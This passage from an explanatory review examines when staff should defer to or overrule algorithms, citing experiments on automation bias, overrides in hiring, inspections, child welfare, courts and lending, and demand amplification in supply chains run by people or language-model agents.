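Suppose the reward is 6, the penalty is 4 and the effort costs 1. The last term is then 0.1, so a person who would be right 80% of the time accepts advice from any machine that is right at least 70% of the time. If the machine is right 72% of the time, solving the problem alone would raise the chance of success by 8 percentage points. That gain is worth 0.8, which is less than the effort costs.

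Holstein and colleagues call this a misalignment of incentives, but whether incentives are misaligned depends on how much the organisation has at stake. If a right answer instead of a wrong one is also worth 10 to the organisation, and the effort is a burden to it too, accepting the machine's answer is the best choice for everyone. The organisation loses when it has more at stake than the person does, as the insurance company did.

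To test the idea, researchers paid 180 people to identify distorted images. Each person had five minutes for up to 30 images, and saw the machine's answer and its level of confidence. People usually did better than the machine on a third of the images, worse on another third, and about equally well on the rest. A baseline group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. A second group earned 3 pence for each correct answer, plus a fixed bonus of 3 pence if they had chosen to solve the image themselves. The third group also earned 3 pence, but its bonus was 6 pence and applied only when the machine was unsure.

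| | Baseline | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the machine's answer without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Correct, all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct, images where people do better | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Payment affects how much people rely on a machine. The fixed bonus reduced reliance the most but also slightly lowered accuracy. Many people in that group chose to "solve" an image and then entered the machine's answer to collect the bonus.

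The targeted bonus raised accuracy where people could contribute most, but it also slowed them down. Multiplying accuracy by images completed gives roughly 15.4 correct answers per person, compared with 16.3 in the baseline group. An employer who needs as many correct answers as possible in five minutes would prefer the baseline, while one who loses heavily from each error might prefer the targeted bonus.

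The baseline group was also fairly selective, accepting the machine's answer for 73% of the images where the machine did better but only 22% of those where people did better. The experiment therefore provides stronger evidence that incentives influence reliance than that ordinary payment makes people defer far too much.

### Workload

Organisations often install a machine so that staff can handle more cases. Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021) note in *Computer Says No* that employers then expect faster decisions from staff, who must also judge the machine's suggestions and remain responsible for the results.

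The heavier the workload, the more other work each check delays. If the insurance reviewer has so many claims that a check worth 16 to the company delays work worth 20, the reviewer is right to skip it, given the number of staff. The locally rational decision may have been made by a manager, who cut the review team to meet a salary budget while another department bore the cost of wrong payments.

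Direct evidence that time pressure increases deference is weaker than this reasoning suggests. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 485 people answered the same type of question, some with a limit of 30 seconds for each. When the chatbot they consulted was wrong, those under pressure followed it 72% of the time and the others 75%. Pressure reduced accuracy, but it didn't make people more likely to accept wrong advice. However, consulting this chatbot took time, and people under pressure did so slightly less often. Time pressure could have a different effect when a workplace system displays its recommendation automatically, because accepting it would be quickest.

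### Blame and accountability

The insurance reviewer's incentive to check also depends on who gets the blame for a missed error. Adensamer and colleagues cite a laboratory study suggesting that people can shift blame for a bad result more easily after delegating a task to a machine than to another person. A reviewer who misses an error can say "the computer approved it", an excuse that isn't available after wrongly overruling the machine. If this excuse reduces the reviewer's personal penalty for a missed error from 50 to 10, the value of a check to the reviewer falls from 0.8 to 0.16.

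Responsibility can also become unclear when a manager chooses the system, a developer builds it, someone else maintains its data, and a caseworker acts on its output. Adensamer and colleagues use the term "responsibility vacuum" for cases where nobody can tell who answers for a particular decision.

Adding a second person does not necessarily help. In another simulator experiment, Skitka had 144 students work alone or in pairs, with both members of each pair responsible for monitoring. The pairs made about as many errors as the students working alone. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions made no significant difference either. But students whose training explained omission and commission errors followed an average of 2.59 out of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training.

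Evidence is mixed on whether accountability reduces automation bias. Adensamer and colleagues, citing work by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick from 2000, report that people who feel accountable for their decisions examine them more thoroughly and show less automation bias. In the study by Mosier and colleagues, however, making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance, perhaps because pilots are already accountable for their decisions at work. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But the researchers looked for this pattern after the experiment and had not controlled which pilots felt accountable, so it may mean only that careful pilots also tend to feel accountable.

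In the insurance example, accountability would make checking worthwhile for the reviewer if it raised their cost of a missed error from 50 to more than 312.50. But this works only if the reviewer can find errors. If the machine gives no reasons and the reviewer can't see the data behind its assessment, a check might catch 10% of errors instead of 80%. It would then save the company an average of 2 and still cost 5, so even a reviewer who bore the full loss of 1,000 would be right to skip it.

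## Do people improve the machine's decisions when they can overrule it?

Letting staff overrule a machine improves an organisation's decisions only if they correct more errors than they introduce. In experiments up to 2023, people on average did not improve on the machine's decisions, although some field studies have found jobs in which they did.

### The average of 106 experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, a machine did alone, and the two did together. Vaccaro and colleagues looked for synergy, where a person and a machine together do better than the better of the two alone.

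Across 370 comparisons, people and machines together scored on average 0.23 standard deviations below the better of the two working alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), but 0.64 standard deviations above people working alone. The machines therefore helped people, but leaving the whole task to whichever was better at it would have helped more.

| Comparisons | Combination's score relative to the better of the two alone |
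|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| People better than the machine | +0.46 |
| Machine better than people | −0.54 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 |

The gain for creative tasks comes from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, although the difference between the results for creative tasks and decisions is statistically significant.

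Whether people improve the machine's decisions depends largely on who is better at the task to begin with. One research team used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the machine alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the machine 69%. In identifying birds in photographs, the machine alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the machine 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

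It is hard to improve on a stronger machine. If people's errors on the hotel reviews were unrelated to the machine's, the two would disagree about 48% of the reviews, and the machine would be right in 69% of those disagreements. People would have to pick the right side more than 69% of the time to beat the machine. Judging by the combination's actual score, they picked it only about 60% of the time, which is better than chance but still made the results worse than the machine's alone.

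On average, neither explaining the machine's answers nor showing its confidence level made a significant difference. The division of work may matter more, but researchers had hardly tested it. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person saw the machine's output and then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned people and machines separate parts of the task in advance. They showed an average gain of 0.22, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a loss.

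### Practice, feedback and newer machines

These experiments may have given people too little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 studies behind the meta-analysis. In a typical study, people worked through about 30 cases in a single session, without practice, and never found out which answers were right. Participants learned the outcomes in only 10 of the 74.

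When people were told the right answers afterwards, the person and machine together scored 0.12 standard deviations above the better of the two alone. Without this feedback, they scored 0.17 below. Neither figure differs clearly from zero, but the gap was wider when the machine also explained its answers, with scores of 0.30 above with feedback and 0.31 below without it. People who learn the right answers can work out which kinds of explanation to believe.

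The evidence for this is still limited. The figure for explanations with feedback comes from 24 comparisons. None of the studies gave feedback to some participants but not others, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. Feedback is also scarce in many jobs. A bank finds out whether the people it lent to repaid, but not whether the people it turned away would have, so its staff may have more in common with the participants who received no feedback.

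Machines have improved a great deal since 2023, so the machine is more often the stronger partner. *The problem with 'human in the loop' AI?* (Kahn, 2025) describes a test of legal research by the evaluation company Vals AI. Lawyers with digital search tools scored 69%, ChatGPT scored 74%, and three specialised AI tools scored between 76% and 78%. Vals AI didn't test lawyers who corrected an AI's draft. The earlier experiments suggest that an average lawyer's corrections might have lowered the AI's score, while an excellent lawyer's could have raised it. A litigator told Kahn that senior lawyers often got the most from AI because they could quickly judge whether its arguments were sound.

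Kahn also describes a study of advertisements for beauty products. Those made entirely by AI raised the click rate by 19%, while those that experts made and AI then edited did worse than the experts' unaided work. Making an advertisement is a creative task, so the gain that Vaccaro and colleagues found for creative work does not hold for all such work.

The order of work can matter as well. Kahn reports a study of diagnosis in which doctors who gave a second opinion on ChatGPT's diagnosis did better than either doctors or ChatGPT alone. When ChatGPT gave the second opinion on the doctor's diagnosis, the results were worse than ChatGPT's alone. A person can therefore improve on a strong machine's decisions, at least in some arrangements.

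### Reasons for overruling a machine

People sometimes ignore a tool's recommendations after seeing that they can be wrong, a tendency that De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) call algorithm aversion in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. It is the opposite of automation bias, and they note that researchers have mostly found it in forecasting, where every method makes some visible errors. Some people will accept less accurate results in return for a little control over the algorithm.

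In a 2017 forecasting experiment by Prahl and Van Swol, cited in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), one visible error significantly reduced people's reliance on an algorithm, while a similar error by a human adviser had little effect. In the 2025 paper's own study, participants set prices in a simulated market. Many adopted an algorithm that would have kept prices high if everyone had followed its advice. But they often overrode its individual recommendations, which prolonged the price wars that broke out when someone undercut the others. These overrides hurt the sellers, though customers in a real market would have benefited from the lower prices.

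The main argument for allowing overrides is that people may have private information that the machine lacks. In *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues quote a manager of restaurant inspections who said that restaurants near a baseball stadium get busier as the season approaches and are more likely to fall behind on hygiene. Software might not take this into account.

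People may also override a machine because they care about something it doesn't measure. This makes overrides hard to judge from the outside. Suppose a bank earns 1,000 on a loan that a customer repays and loses 8,000 on one that a customer doesn't. Lending is worthwhile if the chance of default is below

*1,000 ÷ (1,000 + 8,000) = 11%*

A bank's machine estimates that three loan applicants each have a 20% chance of default and recommends rejecting them all. A loan officer, who gets a bonus of 100 for each loan approved, overrules the machine and approves all three.

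| Officer's reason | True chance of default | Value of a repaid loan | Bank's average result, before the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| To earn the bonus | 20% | 1,000 | −800 |
| The applicant has just signed a large contract | 5% | 1,000 | +550 |
| The applicant will bring the bank more business | 20% | 2,500 | +400 |

In all three cases, the bank's records show only that an officer approved an applicant the machine had rejected. Approving the loan for the bonus is locally rational, because the bank rewards approvals. Approving the applicant with the new contract corrects the machine's prediction. In the last case, the officer accepts the prediction but approves the loan to serve a wider goal, and an auditor who looked only at default rates would wrongly count the approval as a mistake.

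A fourth possibility is that the officer sincerely believes an applicant with a firm handshake will repay. If handshakes don't predict repayment, overriding the algorithm for that reason is an ordinary error.

### Hiring managers

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, tried to find out which of these reasons was at work when managers overruled a job test. In their model, a manager values each applicant by

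*(1 − k) × value to the firm + k × the manager's own preference*

The manager's preference here can be a bias or a mistaken belief, and k measures its weight, from 0 to 1. A manager with a k of 0 overrules the test only when private information justifies it, so those overrides should lead to better hires. A manager with a high k also overrules the test often, but hires worse people. We can therefore learn little from the number of overrides without knowing how the hires turned out.

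The study covered 15 firms that hired people for simple service work, similar to data entry or call-centre jobs. An online questionnaire rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers were free to hire whom they liked. The firms cared about how long people stayed, because new hires received several weeks of paid training and half left within about 99 days. Introducing the questionnaire lengthened the average stay by about 25%.

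Hoffman and colleagues then looked at 91,000 people whom 445 managers hired after the test was introduced. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone while a higher-rated applicant for the same job went unhired. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6% less time.

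The firm hired some of the higher-rated applicants whom managers had passed over in a later month, and how long they stayed supports the same conclusion. The green applicants in this group stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants whom managers had preferred. They also stayed 4% longer than yellow applicants hired as exceptions, but that difference may be due to chance.

The managers may have had a goal that the test didn't measure, such as hiring more productive workers even if they stayed for less time. Hoffman and colleagues had records of output per hour for about a quarter of the hires, and found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive people. Fit with a team, another common reason for trusting a manager's judgement, mattered little because these employees worked individually.

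This makes private information an unlikely explanation for most of the exceptions, but it doesn't show whether the recruiters were mistaken or locally rational. They generally did not supervise the people they hired, and many had targets or incentives of their own. A recruiter who has to fill ten jobs by Friday may take a yellow applicant who can start at once over a green one who needs another week. This would meet the recruiter's target but leave the firm paying to train a replacement three months later. The model combines such motives and honest misjudgement in one term.

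Hoffman and colleagues could see who started work but not who received an offer, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would appear to have overruled the test. The result held when they kept only the groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, which makes this explanation less likely. But nobody assigned managers to make more or fewer exceptions, so the 6% is a correlation and could partly reflect other differences between managers.

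### Restaurant inspectors

Glaeser and colleagues compared people's choices with a machine's more directly. In early 2016, the inspection department of a large American city asked its inspectors to rank the restaurants they planned to visit. Two algorithms also ranked restaurants. One averaged each restaurant's past violations, and the other, a machine-learning model, also used data from the review site Yelp. The department mixed the top choices from all three sources in random order and gave each inspector a single list to work through.

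Each violation carried one, two or five points, depending on its severity. The table covers restaurants that only one of the three sources ranked in its top 20.

| Source of the ranking | Restaurants | Share that inspectors visited | Average violation points found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | 293 | 58% | 6.8 |
| Average of past violations | 97 | 29% | 11.7 |
| Machine-learning model | 108 | 27% | 11.8 |

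The restaurants the algorithms chose had about five more violation points, equivalent to one serious fault such as poor refrigeration, but inspectors were only half as likely to visit them. Algorithm aversion probably doesn't explain this, because the department had told inspectors only that its data team had added some restaurants to their lists.

The inspectors most often cited distance, which would be a sensible reason because the department wanted them to avoid long journeys and the algorithms ignored travel. Glaeser and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing the next restaurant each inspector visited with the nearest unvisited one that an algorithm had picked, and found that the algorithm's choice was often closer.

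The researchers also tested other goals the inspectors might have had. The restaurants inspectors preferred had gone an average of 181 days without an inspection, compared with 165 and 153 for the two algorithms' choices, but the differences could be due to chance. Inspectors didn't find more of the severe violations or concentrate on more popular restaurants.

The inspectors seem to have relied on rules of thumb instead. People involved in the pilot said inspectors expected more violations at older businesses, chains and seafood restaurants. The businesses they chose had been open for an average of 7.3 years, compared with 1.7 and 3.2 years for the algorithms' choices. If the inspectors were trying to find violations and were wrong about where to look, their overrides were mistakes rather than examples of local rationality.

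The evidence is limited because inspectors visited only 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on their lists, and the ones they skipped may have been cleaner. The department may also have had goals that the researchers didn't test, such as treating restaurants fairly or deterring them from breaking the rules. An algorithm that keeps sending inspectors to restaurants with bad records might do poorly on both.

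Better software would probably not have changed much, because the simple average did about as well as the machine-learning model, and the gain disappeared when inspectors decided where to go. Glaeser and colleagues later interviewed 29 inspection departments, all of which left the final choice to inspectors. In one department that offered algorithmic recommendations, 39% of the inspectors had never used them.

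### A retailer's merchants

A randomised experiment at an American-style chain of car-parts shops found that overrides could both help and harm within the same job. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha studied a tool that recommended removing certain parts from certain shops, which the retailer's merchants could overrule. For each of about 4,400 parts, the retailer followed the tool's recommendation in a random 15% of shops and the merchants' decision in the rest.

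Overall, the merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%, but they raised it for parts with growing sales and lowered it for parts with mature or declining sales. A likely reason is that the tool has little sales history to learn from when a part is new, while a merchant may know that a popular car is reaching the age at which the part wears out. For an old part, the sales history already reflects most of what the merchant knows.

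Merchants could have a reason to keep a part beyond its own profits, since a customer who comes in for a rare gasket may also buy oil. But the pattern was similar when the researchers tried to exclude products whose sales might depend on one another. The overrides would be locally rational if merchants were keeping mature parts to protect their own product range, but the results don't distinguish this from excessive optimism about old products.

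### Child-welfare workers

In child protection, workers usually have information that is unavailable to the algorithm. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied the hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave most reports a risk score from 1 to 20, based on official records about the family. When the predicted risk of a child's removal from home was especially high, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to reject the report.

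The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed wrong values into the tool, often zeros where the records contained something else. Most of the scores workers saw were still close to correct, but some were not. The researchers could therefore compare how workers responded to accurate and inaccurate scores without planting errors.

Workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had heard the caller's account, and *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) notes in its summary of the study that they could look up the correct family history themselves. They therefore had more information than an insurance reviewer who sees only the machine's verdict.

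A score counted as wrong in the study if it differed from what the tool would have produced from the right data. The results therefore show that workers noticed faulty scores, but not that their decisions were best for the children. De-Arteaga and colleagues also warn against treating every override as a sign of distrust. A worker may accept that a family is high-risk and still reject the case because someone investigated the family last week.

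*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a later randomised trial of 4,681 children, run with a Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022, that measured what happened to the children. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report and decided whether to send an investigator. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the teams could also see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely the authorities were to place the child in foster care within two years.

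Access to the score reduced children's later hospital admissions for injuries by 21%. A broader index of harm, built from six kinds of hospital visit, fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was only just statistically significant. The teams achieved this by changing which families they investigated. They didn't investigate more families overall, or more of the families with high scores.

Part of the explanation is that the teams had private information. The algorithm used the family's history but not the new allegation, which the team had just heard. A child with no history could have a score of 1 and still need an urgent visit because of a clear report of sexual abuse. The meeting notes suggest that when the teams could see the score, they spent less effort reconstructing the family's past and more on working out what had changed.

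The workers also had a goal that the algorithm didn't measure. The score predicts how much danger a child is in, but the agency wants to know how much an investigation would help. In this county, a score of 20 meant a 48% chance of foster care and a score of 15 meant 14%. Suppose two families have these scores, and caseworkers already visit the one with the higher score. Another investigation would lower that family's risk by only 2 percentage points, while investigating the other family would lower its risk by 7. A team that can investigate only one of them should choose the family with the lower score. Anyone who judged the team by whether it followed the algorithm would count this choice as an error, even though it protects children better.

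This is stronger evidence for overrides than the Allegheny study provides, but the claim of synergy rests on estimates rather than on the randomised comparison. The trial compared teams with and without the score. It had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because that would have been illegal and impractical. Grimon and Mills estimate from other comparisons that the algorithm alone would probably have done worse than the teams that used it.

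### Judges with the same information

Having extra facts doesn't guarantee that people will overrule a machine well. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on judges who receive a computer's estimate of the risk that a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. Judges often overrule these estimates. In the one randomised trial in courts, the estimates made no significant difference to judges' errors.

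Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 62 judges who decided whether to release defendants before trial, and found that some outperformed the algorithm. To see why, they collected details from the case reports that the algorithm didn't use. All the judges had such information, but the more successful ones made better use of it. They were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although this was not a particularly good predictor of misconduct.

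Sentencing is harder to assess because judges have more goals. Stevenson and Doleac studied Virginia, which introduced a risk score to help judges keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Judges' departures from the recommendations were related to an offender's age, marital status, employment and race. If judges had consistently followed the recommendations, there would have been less imprisonment and slightly more reoffending, according to a simulation that Stevenson and Doleac treat cautiously.

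Some of these departures may have served aims that the score leaves out. A judge might spare an employed offender with a high score from prison so that the offender's family keeps its income. Courts also consider how much punishment an offence deserves and whether the sentence will deter others. But judges gave black offenders longer sentences relative to the recommendations, which is hard to connect to any legitimate aim of the court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think this may reflect bias against people outside the judges' own group.

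### How often to step in

Even people with useful information can override a machine too often. Suppose a machine gets 900 out of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions right. One officer overrules it 50 times and is right in 35 of those cases, which raises the total to 920. Another overrules it 300 times and is right in 70. This officer corrects twice as many errors but also reverses 230 correct decisions, which lowers the total to 740. Someone who picked cases at random would be right in only a tenth of them, so the second officer does better than chance. But if both kinds of error are equally harmful, overrides help only when more than half of them are right.

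In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu of Arizona State University describes his field experiment on lending, "The Power of Disagreement", in which loan officers could overrule an algorithm that was already highly accurate. The officers and the algorithm together did better than either alone, but the gains came from a fairly small number of cases, and too much disagreement made the decisions worse.

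Some officers could see the main factors behind the algorithm's recommendation. When these factors seemed to contradict one another, the officers were more likely to overrule the algorithm and more likely to be right in doing so. Seeing the factors hardly changed how often officers overruled the algorithm, but it made them better at choosing when to do so. This differs from the average result for explanations in the meta-analysis, perhaps because these explanations helped officers spot a particular kind of error.

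The officers mainly corrected wrongful rejections, without significantly increasing the number of loans that went bad. A bank that judges overrides only by defaults would miss this benefit, because it doesn't count the good customers it has turned away. In this case, the lender's interest matched the applicants' interest in fair treatment.

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) reports a field experiment at another bank, a large European savings bank, which gave human bankers the final say over an AI's investment advice. These results also did not support the concern that bankers would override the AI inefficiently.

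How a lender judges its loan officers affects whether they use their information for the lender's benefit. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a company that lends to small businesses. According to slides on the study (*The value of Man in AI and Man*), the company relied on human experts until 2020 and on AI alone from 2021 to mid-2023. It then brought loan officers back to make the final decisions, partly to reach customers for whom "soft" information, which is hard to put into a database, might matter more.

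The officers added more profit to the AI's recommendations when they collected and used more soft information. They added less when they were mentally tired or averse to algorithms, or when their interests differed from the company's. Chen and colleagues also found that soft information was worth more when the company judged officers on both the number and the quality of the loans they approved.

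Suppose, for example, that the bank replaced its bonus of 100 for each approval with a payment to the officer of 100 for each loan repaid and a deduction of 800 for each default. The officer would then gain from a loan only when the chance of default was below 11%, which is also the bank's limit. The officer would no longer make the approval that was only for the bonus, but would still make the one based on the new contract. However, the officer would also reject the applicant who was going to bring more business, because the officer would lose an average of 80 on a loan worth 400 to the bank.

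## When does adding a machine amplify mistakes across an organisation, and when does it dampen them?

A bank can judge most loans one at a time because one loan rarely affects the next. In a supply chain or a software team, each decision becomes the starting point for someone else's, so a mistake can grow or shrink as it passes from one decision to the next. A machine at any point in that sequence can amplify or dampen the mistake.

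### Measuring amplification

Supply-chain researchers measure the effect with a ratio:

*amplification = variation passed on ÷ variation received*

Researchers usually measure variation by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. If a shop's sales have a variance of 4 and its orders have a variance of 10, its amplification is the ratio of the two, 10/4 = 2.5. A ratio above 1 means the supplier faces more variable demand than the shop does, while a ratio below 1 means the shop absorbs some of the variation. A low ratio is not always good, because a shop that orders the same quantity every week has a ratio of zero but will run out of stock if demand rises.

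Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the bullwhip effect in a simple supply chain*, calculated how much amplification can come from forecasting and delivery times. One of them sets out the steps in a lecture (Simchi-Levi, in *Analysis of Inventory Models with Limited Demand Information*). A shop forecasts demand by averaging its sales over the last *p* weeks. It keeps enough stock, on hand or on order, to cover *L* weeks, where *L* is the delivery time plus one. Each week it replaces what it sold and adjusts for any change in the forecast, so

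*order = (1 + L/p) × latest week's sales − (L/p) × sales in the week that drops out of the average*

If sales in different weeks are independent, the variance of the order is the variance of sales multiplied by the sum of the two squared coefficients:

*amplification = (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²*

This is a lower bound for symmetric demand, because a shop that also recalculates its safety stock from the same few weeks can pass on more variation. With an *L* of 2, the bound is 2.5 for a four-week average and about 1.4 for a twelve-week average. Suppose a customer unexpectedly buys eight extra units. With the four-week average, the forecast rises by two units a week, so the shop orders eight units to replace those it sold and four more. Four weeks later, when the unusual week drops out of the average, it orders four fewer. The supplier sees orders surge and then slump, although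 the market has not changed.

A machine that reacts to every new sale behaves like the short average, and one that treats the extra eight units as chance behaves like the long one. When demand is stable, the long average also gives the smaller forecast error, so the forecasting team and the supplier both prefer it. If demand sometimes shifts, the team may instead choose a short average because it catches real changes sooner, but the supplier then has to deal with the false alarms.

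The effect builds up along a chain. The lecture also gives formulas for several companies in a row, with and without a shared forecast. For three companies that each have an *L* of 2, they give the following amplification at the end of the chain:

| | Each company forecasts from the orders it receives | All three use the retailer's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Four-week average | At least 15.6 | 8.5 |
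| Twelve-week average | At least 2.7 | 2.5 |

Sharing the forecast helps because the companies no longer mistake one another's reactions for changes in demand. In this example, though, using a steadier forecast helps more than sharing a volatile one.

### One machine in a chain of people

In the beer game, the four-position supply chain that Sterman used, people amplify orders partly because they forget what they have already ordered. Oroojlooyjadid, Nazari and colleagues (2017), in *A Deep Q-Network for the Beer Game*, put a machine in one position. A deep Q-network is a neural network that learns by trial and error what each action is likely to cost in the long run. This one was trained on up to 60,000 games. In each period, it received data only on its own position's stock and orders, and chose how much more or less to order than its customer had ordered.

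The researchers first explain why training a separate network for each position on only that position's costs would fail. In the usual version of their game, every position pays for stock but only the retailer pays for shortages, so the other three keep their costs lowest by never ordering. Their networks would each meet their own target, but the retailer would have no beer to sell. To avoid this, the researchers penalised the network for the whole team's cost after each training game.

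When its three partners followed the best available ordering rule, the network's team had costs that were on average 2.3% higher than those of a team that used the rule in all four positions. The result was very different when its partners followed a formula for human ordering like Sterman's. A team of four such players had costs of 45.1 per period. The table shows the total cost after replacing one of them, either with a fixed rule that would be best if the other players ordered perfectly or with the trained network.

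| Position replaced | Total cost with the fixed rule | Total cost with the network |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 36.5 | 35.1 |
| Wholesaler | 33.3 | 25.7 |
| Distributor | 33.0 | 18.3 |
| Factory | 31.5 | 6.6 |

The fixed rule cut the factory's own cost from 12.6 to 0.07, but the other three positions together saved only about 1. With the network in the factory, the combined cost of those three positions fell from 32.5 to 6.6. The network had learned how its partners overreacted and placed orders that limited the resulting costs.

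The factory is not always the best place for a machine. The network there benefited because shortages cost nothing outside the retailer. In a harder version, where every position incurred shortage costs, the network improved on the fixed rule by only 11% in the factory, compared with 38% at the wholesaler. The study measured cost rather than variation in orders, and it simulated human players with formulas that never changed in response to the machine.

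People seem to order more steadily when they play alongside predictable machines. In *Order Stability in Supply Chains*, Croson, Donohue and colleagues simplified the beer game until it should have been trivial. Customers ordered four cases every week, everyone knew this, and the chain started in balance, so each player only had to pass on the order they received. Orders still swung, and many players said afterwards that they couldn't predict what their teammates would do. In another version, one person played with three computers that followed the best rule. People's orders then swung significantly less than in the all-human game, although most people still gave too little weight to beer they had already ordered.

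One good machine therefore steadies a chain of people when it is designed to reduce costs across the whole chain, accounts for how its partners actually behave, and is placed where its choices affect theirs. It also helps if the people know what the machine will do. A machine that only does its own job well may reduce its own costs but do little to reduce anyone else's.

Putting a stronger model in one position can raise costs for the whole supply chain. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) filled all four positions with language models, then replaced one weaker model with a stronger one from the same company. They ran each arrangement 32 times. When the stronger model played the wholesaler, distributor or factory and had data only on its own position, its own costs fell but the chain's total cost rose. This pattern disappeared when the models had data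 on one another's stock and unfilled orders.

This is close to a pure case of local rationality, because the replacement was better at its task and the chain did worse. Jiang and colleagues describe the models as self-interested, but the game assigned each player the goal of minimising its own cost, so the result is better evidence about that goal than about the models' character. All the players were machines, so the experiment does not show what happens when a strong machine joins a team of people.

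### Chains run entirely by language models

Some language models can now run the whole beer game at lower cost than students. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared several models with more than 100 students at Georgia Tech. GPT-4o mini, an older model, had roughly double the students' costs. GPT-5 mini's costs were 33% lower than the students', and those of Qwen-3 4B, a small model trained to reason, were 77% lower.

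Results varied widely around the averages. The researchers played the same 25-week game 30 times with each model, with identical customers and instructions. The cost with GPT-5 mini averaged 3,927 but reached 8,644 in the worst game. With Qwen, the retailer's orders barely differed between games, but the distributor's and factory's orders differed widely, and more so as the weeks went by. Even with constant customer demand, small differences in early orders grew along the chain and over time, an effect Long and colleagues call the agent bullwhip.

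Long and colleagues asked the model for 10 and then 100 answers for each order and used the most common one, but the instability remained. Taking the most common answer removes chance differences between answers, but it can't correct a mistake that most of them share, such as overreacting to a backlog.

Training helped only when a single model learned from experience in all four positions. Installing that version of Qwen in every position cut the average cost from 1,585 to 952 and the worst from 2,847 to 1,353. Separate copies, each trained in one position on that position's costs, did worse than the untrained model. Long and colleagues attribute the improvement to training on system-wide costs, but their main results come from a version that rewarded each decision according to the later costs of the position that made it. Both methods therefore used local costs, and the clearest difference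 between them is that one model learned every job. That model may have coordinated better because it had been trained as its own supplier and customer, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation directly.

#### Why the measured ratios differ so much

Two studies from November 2026 seem to contradict each other. In *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026), three small language models each ran a four-company supply chain and amplified customer demand by 7 to 25 times at the retailer alone. In *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026), four larger models kept the average amplification ratio below 1 at every position in normal conditions. In the same game, a formula for human ordering reached 3.8 at the factory.

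The studies differ in their games as well as their models. Amar's textbook ordering rule updated its forecast after every order and amplified variation in demand about sixfold at the retailer. Joo and colleagues told every company how likely each level of demand was, so their textbook rule had nothing to forecast and passed on demand almost unchanged. The contrast fits Chen, Drezner and colleagues' formula, in which reacting to recent sales creates variation.

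Amar's models also ordered in bursts. One retailer's orders ran 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12, 0, although placing a small order cost no more than placing none. The pilot can show that these small models amplified demand, but not reliably by how much, because it used only three demand patterns of 12 periods each. When Amar repeated games with the same customers and the same model, amplification at the far end of the chain went from 8 to 134 in one case. In an early round, the software also recorded failed calls to the models as orders of zero, which made the models look more erratic than they were.

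#### A warning that everyone receives

Joo and colleagues then gave their models a storm warning. In their game, a port lies between an overseas factory and an importer, which supplies a wholesaler and a retailer. On day 11, all four companies learn that a typhoon has a 50% chance of closing the port from day 17. On day 15, an update raises the chance to 70% or lowers it to 30%. If the port closes, it stays shut for three days and then needs time to clear its backlog.

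A simple rule shows how a sensible response to a warning can raise costs across the supply chain. Only the importer's supplies come through the port. If it alone adds stock, equal to half of the expected shortage, the warning lowers the chain's average cost by 6.3, or about 1%. If each of the four companies adds stock equal to the full expected shortage, the warning raises the average cost by 62.8. The retailer and wholesaler draw stock away from the importer just before its supply stops. When the port does close after a 70% warning, this cuts the retailer's backlog from 66 to 38 but raises the importer's from 108 to 147.

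Most of the language models made a similar mistake, although they were told to minimise the whole chain's cost. The table compares the models with a rule under which the importer adds stock equal to the full expected shortage and no one else adds any.

| | Cost in normal weather | Extra orders after a warning that worsens (rule = 1) | Share of stock on order taken into account | Change in cost due to warnings |
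|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 593 | 1.0 | 100% | −2 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 | 0.9 | 69–90% | +17 |
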